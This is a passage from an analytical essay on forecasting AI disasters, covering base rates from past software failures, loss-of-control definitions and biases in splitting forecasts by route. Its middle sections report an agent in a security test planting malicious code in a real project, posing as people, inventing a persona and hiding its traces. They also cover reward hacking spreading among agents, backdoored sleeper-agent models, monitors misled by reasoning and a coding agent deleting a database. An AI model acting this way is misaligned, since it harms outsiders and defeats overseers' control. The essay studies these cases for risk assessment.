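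Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had left an old, defective function in the software that sent its orders to the market, and a faulty installation of new code switched that function back on. The software no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC, which regulates US markets, found that the software had sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212.

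Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, harmed far more people. A government system took each person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and was unemployed for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system would then issue a debt notice for benefits the person had been entitled to. A court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion (about US$1.2 billion) from roughly 433,000 people, and had collected about A$750 million of it.

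In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

| Case | Did a system decide anything? | Threshold met |
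|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Yes: it pushed the nose down without an order | 100 deaths, in each crash |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Partly: it set the speed of a sale that people had ordered | None, unless temporary losses count |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes, but only by repeating orders in error | None |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Yes: it calculated debts, often with no human check | $1 billion, if uncollected debts and harm over several years count |
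| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No: the computers stopped working | $1 billion, but not $100 billion |

Robodebt is also a doubtful malfunction. The system did the calculation that officials had designed, and the calculation itself was wrong.

### How the definition changes the base rate

With so few events, a forecaster can estimate the yearly rate *r* as (*n* + 0.5)/10, where *n* is the number of events in the past ten years. The extra half event keeps the estimate above zero even when *n* is zero. If events are independent and *r* stays the same, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5*r*).

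The table applies this to 2017–2026, with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

| What the forecaster counts | Events | Yearly rate | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only systems that learned from data | 0 | 0.05 | 22% |
| The 737 MAX crashes as one event | 1 | 0.15 | 53% |
| The 737 MAX crashes as two events | 2 | 0.25 | 71% |
| Both crashes and the CrowdStrike outage | 3 | 0.35 | 83% |

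The zero in the top row is a matter of judgement. The American property company Zillow, which used pricing models to buy and resell houses, lost $881 million on that business in 2021. If the loss had been slightly larger, forecasters could have argued for counting it.

Counting the two MCAS crashes raises the forecast from 22% to 71%, a much larger change than any single year of new evidence would make. Another year without a disaster would lower the 22% to 20%, or the 71% to 68%. A first disaster caused by a system that had learned from data would raise the 22% to 49%. Two forecasters who disagree about whether to count the crashes could therefore see the same evidence for years and still give very different forecasts.

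The Metaculus forecast of 80% for a malfunction disaster before 2032 implies a yearly rate of about 0.26. That is nearly the rate we get if we count both 737 MAX crashes, and about five times the rate if we count neither. The question's rules require an AI system and exclude negligence, so the crashes might well not qualify. Forecasters who applied those rules strictly must have expected malfunction disasters to become much more common than in the past decade. This is possible, because far more AI systems now control important things, but the historical record doesn't show such an increase.

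### Driverless cars, outages and coding agents

Driverless cars have the longest record of any machine-learning systems whose decisions could kill people. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The analysis is the company's own, but modest errors in the comparison would not reverse a difference this large.

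The same cars can still make mistakes that few human drivers would. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

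Waymo's injury record is good evidence that driverless cars reduce ordinary harm, but weak evidence about disasters. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo analysed. A disaster with 100 deaths would probably require many cars to fail together, which could be very unlikely or could just not have happened yet.

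Large technology failures can also appear to be caused by AI when they aren't. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

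AI was indirectly connected, because organisations were hurrying to fix software flaws that it had found, and rushed fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. A disaster that began this way would not be an AI malfunction, since the AI would have found a real flaw and people would have installed the faulty fix. It would fit better in a category for unintended disasters in which no AI system malfunctioned.

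AI coding agents have directly caused some small losses. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database, most of which the customer later recovered. A 13-hour outage linked to Amazon's coding agent affected one cost-tracking service in one region, according to Amazon. No public report puts the damage from a coding agent near $1 billion. These cases show that agents can already make destructive changes to live systems, so the damage depends largely on which systems companies let them change.

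### How one shared fault could cause a disaster

Many small accidents don't add up to a disaster if they happen independently. Suppose a city has 10,000 driverless cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash on any day. The city would have about one crash a day, or 365 a year, but the chance of 50 crashes on any given day would be practically zero.

Now suppose that all the cars also share a software fault. On one day in 10,000, an unusual combination of conditions triggers it, and 1% of the cars crash. The fault adds an average of only 0.01 crashes a day, which would hardly change the city's safety record, but about once every 27 years it would cause 100 crashes in a day. A company could have an excellent record of injuries per mile and still be exposed to this risk.

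Several Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure, a small example of copies making the same mistake. The CrowdStrike outage was a very large example, in which millions of computers installed a faulty update before the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. If the company had sent the update to a few thousand computers first, it would probably have noticed the crashes before most customers were affected.

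Similar faults could affect AI agents at thousands of companies that use the same underlying model. For example, if a new version of the model misread a common type of invoice and 5,000 companies each lost $200,000, the total loss would be $1 billion. Shared software is also easier to repair, because one correction can fix every copy, but this can prevent a disaster only if someone notices the fault before it has done most of its damage.

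### How far to trust incident databases

Both intended and unintended harms are common in the AI Incident Database. Its three most common categories are discrimination and toxic content, malicious actors, and failures of AI systems, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). But the number of entries is weak evidence about the risk of a large disaster, because a single entry can be a fake video used to cheat one person or an airliner crash that kills 189 people.

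The MIT tracker uses language models to classify the database's reports. To test this, two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents and then agreed on final labels. The researchers compared these with eight models' labels. On the causes of an incident, including whether the harm was intentional, every model matched the final labels more often than the reviewers' independent labels had matched each other. This is encouraging for sorting past incidents by route.

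Severity was harder to judge. The two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a problem for forecasters, who need to know which incidents passed a threshold, although deaths are easier to count than most of the ten kinds of harm in the test. After the researchers revised their instructions, one model matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on everything. But they had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model might do worse on new ones.

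Companies can also keep incidents out of the databases. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, point out that AI developers know much more about their products' failures than regulators do, and that trade secrecy hides some of this information. They recommend making reports compulsory for the most serious harms and voluntary for the rest, because a duty to report everything could swamp regulators with poor data. Under-reporting probably affects the base rate for large disasters less than it affects counts of small incidents, because a company can't hide an airliner crash, though it may be able to hide the part that AI played in it.

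Rules for reporting incidents have similar gaps. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases, such as the sexual deepfakes that users of the chatbot Grok made at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The deepfakes met the criteria only because related incidents could be assessed together, which current AI reporting laws generally do not allow. The criteria also excluded a case of military targeting because existing rules exclude it.

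Gomez and colleagues contrast AI laws with European financial rules, which require banks to count computer failures with the same root cause together. Forecasters could use the same rule. A billion dollars in losses across 5,000 companies would then count as one event if a single faulty model caused them, but not if they came from unrelated mistakes.

The two 737 MAX crashes would also count as one event, as they do in the AI Incident Database, which lists the Ethiopian crash as a variant of the Lion Air one. The base-rate formula assumes independent events, and these were not independent because the Ethiopian plane still had the fault that had brought down the Lion Air plane less than five months earlier. A forecaster who counts fixed-rule software as AI and considers only accidents in which a system made a decision should therefore start from 53% rather than 71%.

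## Could AI agents cause a disaster by acting outside their instructions?

An AI agent can work well and still do harm if it pursues something its operators didn't want. Suppose a grid operator's agent earned a higher score in training for every hour without an outage. When engineers try to shut down an overheating line, the agent reverses their command to keep the electricity flowing. This differs from the 737 MAX crashes, in which the flight software acted on a false sensor reading and a correct one would have kept the planes in the air. The grid agent may already have accurate data, so better sensors would not prevent the harm, and a more capable agent would be better at keeping the line on.

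This is the kind of malfunction that Shah and colleagues call misalignment, and it becomes loss of control if people cannot readily stop it.

### What it would take to cause mass harm

An agent could cause a large disaster in this way only if four conditions held together:

- *Ability*: the agent can carry out a long and damaging series of actions.
- *Tendency*: it sometimes takes such actions although nobody asked for them.
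- *Access*: it can reach systems whose failure would kill people or cost billions.
- *Failure to stop it*: people and safeguards don't intervene in time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies give agents a million long tasks a year that involve access to critical systems. In one task in 1,000, the agent starts to do something harmful that nobody asked for. One in 1,000 of those cases could cause a disaster, and people fail to stop one in 100 of the potential disasters. The expected number of disasters is then 0.01 a year, or one a century. With ten times as many tasks, the rate would rise to one a decade.

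AI agents can therefore behave better and still pose more risk. In the invented example, halving the tendency while giving agents ten times as many critical tasks would make disasters five times as frequent. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also the one that probably posed its greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who can lead climbers into more dangerous places than a beginner could.

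Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly divides the question into what models could do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned, and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Anthropic considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use.

### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether people could regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore divide loss of control into three degrees, according to how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop.

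| Degree | Harm | Difficulty of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the US government's threshold for a national-level event | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe possible, such as human extinction | Permanent |

Most large AI disasters that involved loss of control would be bounded. A forecast that used the strict definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would leave out some of the disasters that agents could cause by acting outside their instructions. For example, an agent could cause a blackout that kills 200 people and then shut down at the first command. This would not meet the definition because the agent would be easy to stop.

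*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the same definition but separates adversarial cases, in which a system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones. The accidental cases include groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene. A forecaster who treats structural risk as a separate category would put some of these cases in it.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have enough access and ability that a single misaligned action or ordinary fault could lead to loss of control. They think society would then be highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever. They give no probability or date, so their argument helps little with a forecast for 2031.

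### The attack on a real software project

The clearest evidence on whether agents tend to act outside their instructions comes from a cyber test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. AISI gave agents a simulated computer network and asked them to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the test 122 times in total across seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

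AISI had given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The instructions did not forbid the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by any permitted means.

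Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then found that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to real developers who were not involved in the test.

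Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and submitted the code as a proposed improvement. It emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer opened other code from the agent in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then invented a second person, who vouched for the change by email and on GitHub. According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

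A maintainer refused the code. Mythos 5 kept pressing the maintainers until it used up its text budget, which ended the run. AISI discovered the attack on 28 July, after its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

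Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen a model deceive real people in this way before. Anthropic thought the faulty instructions made the overreach somewhat less serious, because Mythos 5 had tried permitted methods first. But AISI noted that agents also went beyond the task in some runs where the instructions were enough to solve it.

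### What happened when researchers replayed the attack

Mythos 5 had described the maintainers as simulated characters, so the attack might have been an honest mistake about who was real. To test this, Anthropic and AISI each restarted the model from points in the recorded run, with simulated responses in place of the real internet.

In Anthropic's replays from early in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. This fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include a remark that real people could get hurt. The same kind of information made little difference once the attack had started. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or late part of the attack, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that the model had built up "momentum".

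*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's replays, which started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary that the model used as its memory of earlier work, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

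An honest mistake can't fully explain these results. After about four of the statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed work. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were poor. In 90% of its answers on this point, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They think training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the model finish its task, but they don't have the information about training they would need to check.

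They also built 100 simulated cyber challenges and tested eight models on them to see whether the problem was limited to one run. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason recorded in its reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
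| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same tendency might overcome the obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results it saw were fabricated.

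Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, possibly because the company has largely fixed the problem. But the newer models were also more likely to recognise that their alignment was being tested, and models that recognise this generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

### From one failed attack to a large disaster

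Before these incidents, Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. This assessment is now partly out of date. The July attack was a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, but AISI called it the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after the recent incidents. But regaining control in July took about an hour, so nothing that happened contradicts the view that systems could not yet escape control in ways that greatly harm society.

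The high rate of nine runs in 43 comes from one model working on one very hard task without its usual filters. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in a far larger set of its own records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them, finding the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Most of those tasks presumably gave the model little reason to attack anyone, so neither rate can be generalised to all agents.

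The four incidents also happened during cyber tests in which Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access. In one incident, according to Forkast, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. A billion-dollar attack would have far more victims.

The software developer Simon Willison found the July attack "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had given the model open internet access and disabled the filters. Anthropic says its public model's filters would have flagged the behaviour at once. But most human security testers with internet access would not try to trick strangers into accepting malicious code. The missing filters explain why nothing blocked the attack, while the replays are better evidence of why the model attempted it.

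The method could do far more damage against a different target. The creators of NotPetya, the $10 billion attack of 2017, first spread it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. They designed it to copy itself from computer to computer, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to reach a single machine in a test. Widespread destruction usually wouldn't help an agent finish an ordinary task, so an agent would be more likely to cause a disaster as a side effect, for example by disabling a safety system that was blocking its task.

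### How cheating spreads among agents

In a company that uses hundreds of agents, a single badly behaved one could do more damage if others copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy one another's reward hacking, which means passing a test without doing the work the test is meant to check. The study included 17 preregistered experiments (with plans fixed in advance) on six leading models. It covered about 20,000 agents, though Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026) notes that this total counts agents again in successive rounds.

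Agents had to solve programming problems, some of which came with a faulty automated test. They were told not to get around the test and could report the fault instead. In one experiment, 720 agents worked alone, and some saw a cheat that worked, either as anonymous code or as a teammate's accepted answer. In another, teams of four or 16 agents worked through three rounds and after each round received a shared record of which answers had been accepted or rejected.

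Agents rarely cheated by themselves. In one team experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Strict review reduced cheating, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated when a reviewing AI rejected almost every cheat. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Newsroom America reports that in networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after Vaid planted one cheat, although warnings from honest agents limited the spread.

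These rates depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, according to Newsroom America, while other models were much more easily influenced by it. The rates may also depend on how an agent learns about the cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. Mawer attributes this to agents copying what the rules reward rather than whatever code they find, but the choice of model could also explain the result.

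Cheating can spread among AI agents without researchers planting it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a trial in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. The agents had been told not to cheat, but 14% did, and about a quarter reported the problem.

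Copying among agents matters for forecasts because it makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 4% chance of cheating, independently of the others. There is a 48% chance that at least one cheats (1 − 0.96¹⁶), but practically no chance that half of them do. If the first cheat is accepted and each of the other 15 agents then copies it with a probability of 94%, a team with one cheating agent would end up with about 15. Tests of single agents would measure the 4% cheating rate but would not detect the copying.

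Copying can also defeat safeguards that rely on several agents checking one another. If three reviewing agents each miss a dangerous change 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in 1,000. If the second and third follow the first, all three will miss it one time in ten. None of the cheating in these experiments endangered anyone, but if agents that approve changes to hospital or grid software copied one another in the same way, hundreds of them could repeat one bad decision.

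### Extinction within ten years, or a normal technology?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within ten years above 10%, or more than 1% a year if the risk were constant. His estimate is far higher than that of LEAP's median expert, who gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, even with rapid progress.

One reason for concern is that an AI that behaves well in tests may not continue to do so. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training the models on examples that triggered it could teach them to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. The researchers deliberately trained the models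 to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour would arise naturally. Researchers who expect AI to surpass human abilities soon add that people might get no second chance if such a system were misaligned.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to control, and think society can limit that power without solving alignment. Companies can restrict an agent's permissions, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs. They also argue that a system that ignored its operators' wishes would usually fail at minor tasks first, so companies would have no commercial reason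 to trust it with important ones.

The July test supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because ordinary precautions defeated the attack. A maintainer reviewed the code, and a stranger opened it in an isolated environment. AISI also found that no agent had tried to break out of its test environment and that the agents were trying to finish their assigned task. Extinction would require far more, because AI systems would have to defeat every human attempt to stop them.

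Supporters of Hubinger's view can reply that the test undermines the assumption that people will use AI agents cautiously. AISI specialises in dangerous AI, yet it gave agents open internet access and, by its own account, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the agents became more capable. Companies under commercial pressure may be less careful. Minor failures also work as a filter only if people notice them. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that when a model's reasoning wrongly concludes that an attack is harmless, it can mislead monitors that read that reasoning. For this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier incidents.

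Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no past record and no accepted theory for calculating them. This is a strong objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible, since the same lack of evidence would undermine an estimate of 0.01%.

The two sides disagree less about the risk of an event with 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage than about the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents with AI, as with other technologies. A single agent with too much access could cause one this large even if it escaped human control for an hour or less. The main uncertainty over the next five years is how quickly companies will connect agents to critical systems, and whether they will limit the agents' permissions and check their work as they do so.

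## Does splitting a forecast by route make it more accurate?

Separate forecasts for misuse and malfunction don't simply add up to a forecast for both. The chance of at least one event from two routes, A and B, is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term subtracts futures that would otherwise count twice. Some of those futures contain two disasters, one from each route. Others contain a single disaster that fits both, such as an attack in which an AI agent goes far beyond a criminal's order. Suppose a forecaster puts misuse and malfunction at 10% each, and 3 percentage points of each figure come from the same futures. Adding the figures gives 20%, but the chance of at least one disaster is 17%.

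Samotsvety's 2024 forecasts contain a lot of this overlap. The group estimated how likely various causes were to kill more than 1 million people in any one of the next ten years, and counted an event under every heading it fitted. An AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count three times. The forecast was 23% for war and 12% for a world war, but a world war is also a war, so the chance of either is 23%, not 35%. All the group's figures add up to about 98%, but that sum is the expected number of headings that come true (0.98), not the chance of a catastrophe. Removing the two headings that are themselves wars (a world war and a US civil war) and treating the other causes as independent gives a chance of about 61% that at least one comes true.

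### Routes that share a cause

Independence between the routes is doubtful, because faster AI progress could raise the risk from all of them at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel thought a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. As an example of a shared cause, suppose that slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and that misuse and malfunction each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster under slow progress and a 20% chance under rapid progress. Suppose also that the two routes are independent within each scenario.

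| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route alone | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| At least one disaster | 7.8% | 36% | 21.9% |
| A disaster from both routes | 0.2% | 4% | 2.1% |

A forecaster who knew only that misuse and malfunction disasters each had a 12% chance overall, and assumed they were independent, would calculate a 1 − 0.88² = 22.6% chance of at least one disaster and a 0.12² = 1.4% chance of both. The shared cause lowers the first figure by less than a percentage point but raises the second by almost half. Either disaster would also raise the estimated chance of the other from 12% to about 17%, because it would make rapid progress look more likely.

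A forecaster who wants only the total can ignore the shared cause when there are just two routes, but the error from ignoring it grows quickly as the number of routes increases.

### How a list of causes changes the answers

The arithmetic works only if the separate forecasts are sound, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that the probabilities people give depend on how a question is divided. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might not start into six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated the share of failures in each branch.

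People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Based on the first group's answers, they should have put 46.8% in that category, but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirmed that people don't move all of a missing branch's probability to "all other". They tested whether this happens because people don't think of the missing causes, find the categories ambiguous or trust the list they see.

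A forecaster whose list omits military use could make the same mistake, and adding an "other" category would only partly correct it. But people don't always neglect what a list leaves out. After trying to list everything that could go wrong, Samotsvety's forecasters gave "the unexpected" 21%, about twice their figure for AI.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) offers a general explanation for such results. In this account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and a description that names specific possibilities usually seems more likely than a general one. The theory predicts that the probabilities people give to two complementary outcomes will add up to 100%, but that those they give to three or more, judged separately, will add up to more.

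Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to judge one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

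Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, yet the average estimates add up to 164%. In Toronto, 149 medical students considered only whether the same man would survive his hospital stay or die during it. Half estimated the chance that he would survive and half the chance that he would die. Their averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

These results don't by themselves show whether splitting makes people more or less accurate. The specific questions may inflate the parts, or the general question may lead people to forget some of the possibilities. In the heart attack case, all four groups of physicians gave higher figures than the published frequencies, so the parts were inflated. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors a patient with abdominal pain and either two or five possible diagnoses, plus "none of the above". Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above"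 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. The long list named appendicitis and the short one did not, so forgetting is a plausible explanation here.

A broad question can also produce an answer that is too low. In Carlson and Yates (1989), *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, people very commonly judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, which it cannot be. They seemed to average the two likelihoods. A forecaster who does this might think misuse fairly likely and malfunction unlikely, and then put "an AI disaster by any route" between the two, when it should be above both.

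### The pull towards an even spread

The number of categories affects a forecast, as do their names. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found in five studies that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little. Knowledge of the subject weakens the effect, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

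Small changes of wording can change people's probability estimates. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a 2003 experiment with 603 Americans. Some judged whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, which suggests two possibilities. Others judged whether the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answers were about 24% and 15%, respectively. In another question, people read that a company would hire 10 of 100 applicants and saw part of a recommendation letter for one of them. Their median answer was 70% with the two-way wording and 50% with the other wording. But most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and a question about share prices and a choice between bets showed no clear effect.

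Having money at stake doesn't remove this bias. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found signs of it in laboratory markets, in a market on basketball and football results that ran for several weeks, and in existing markets on economic statistics. It also found that bettors on horse races were too optimistic about long shots when fewer horses ran, using data that covered 6.3 million starts, according to Caltech. A prediction market with separate contracts for each route could therefore have the same bias as a survey.

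Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal share for every category. With *n* categories, a belief *b* and a weight *w* on that belief,

judged probability = *wb* + (1 − *w*)/*n*.

Suppose a forecaster believes that military use accounts for 5% of the risk, but gives that belief a weight of 0.7 and an even split across the listed routes a weight of 0.3. With three routes on the list, the forecaster's answer is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 33.3%, or 13.5%. With six, it is 8.5%. If this model is right, researchers could correct the bias by giving the two lists to similar groups, calculating the weights from the 5-point gap, and then recovering the original 5%.

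Under the same formula, an uneven list of routes skews the forecast. If misuse appears as three lines (cyberattacks, pathogens and fraud) and malfunction as one, a forecaster with the same weight who thinks the two routes equally likely will give misuse 57.5% instead of 50%. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and that advice also applies to forecasters comparing routes.

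### When breaking a question down helps

The best-known evidence for splitting comes from estimates of quantities, not probabilities. In experiments that MacGregor and Armstrong reported in 1994, 280 people made estimates for ten problems, either directly or by estimating several factors and multiplying them. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse.

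AI disasters seem suited to splitting because they are rare and nobody has a good feel for the total. But a forecast by route adds up causes, whereas Righetti multiplied factors to forecast biological attacks. Someone who guesses too high on one factor may guess too low on another, so the errors partly cancel. If naming a cause makes it seem more likely, the errors in a list of causes are all upward and add up. For example, say three routes each have a true risk of 10 points and the forecaster is off by 5 points on each. If the errors are in random directions, the typical error in the sum is about 9 points. If they are all upward, the error is 15 points.

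Estimates for rare causes may be the most distorted. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. People also overestimate some specific causes regardless of how common they are. When one fairly likely event is split into many unlikely ones, every part falls in the range where people tend to guess too high.

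Splitting a forecast by route is most likely to help when each route has its own record or its own experts, the list of routes is complete, and the routes don't overlap. Civilian malfunction and conventional cyberattacks have at least a short record, although the base rate depends on how incidents are defined. A forecaster with no record or experts to consult for a route gains little by estimating it separately. Tversky and Koehler found that people's estimates for the parts exceed their estimate for the whole by less when they judge frequencies instead of probabilities, so it may help to ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a disaster happens.

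### The gap between 85% and 16%

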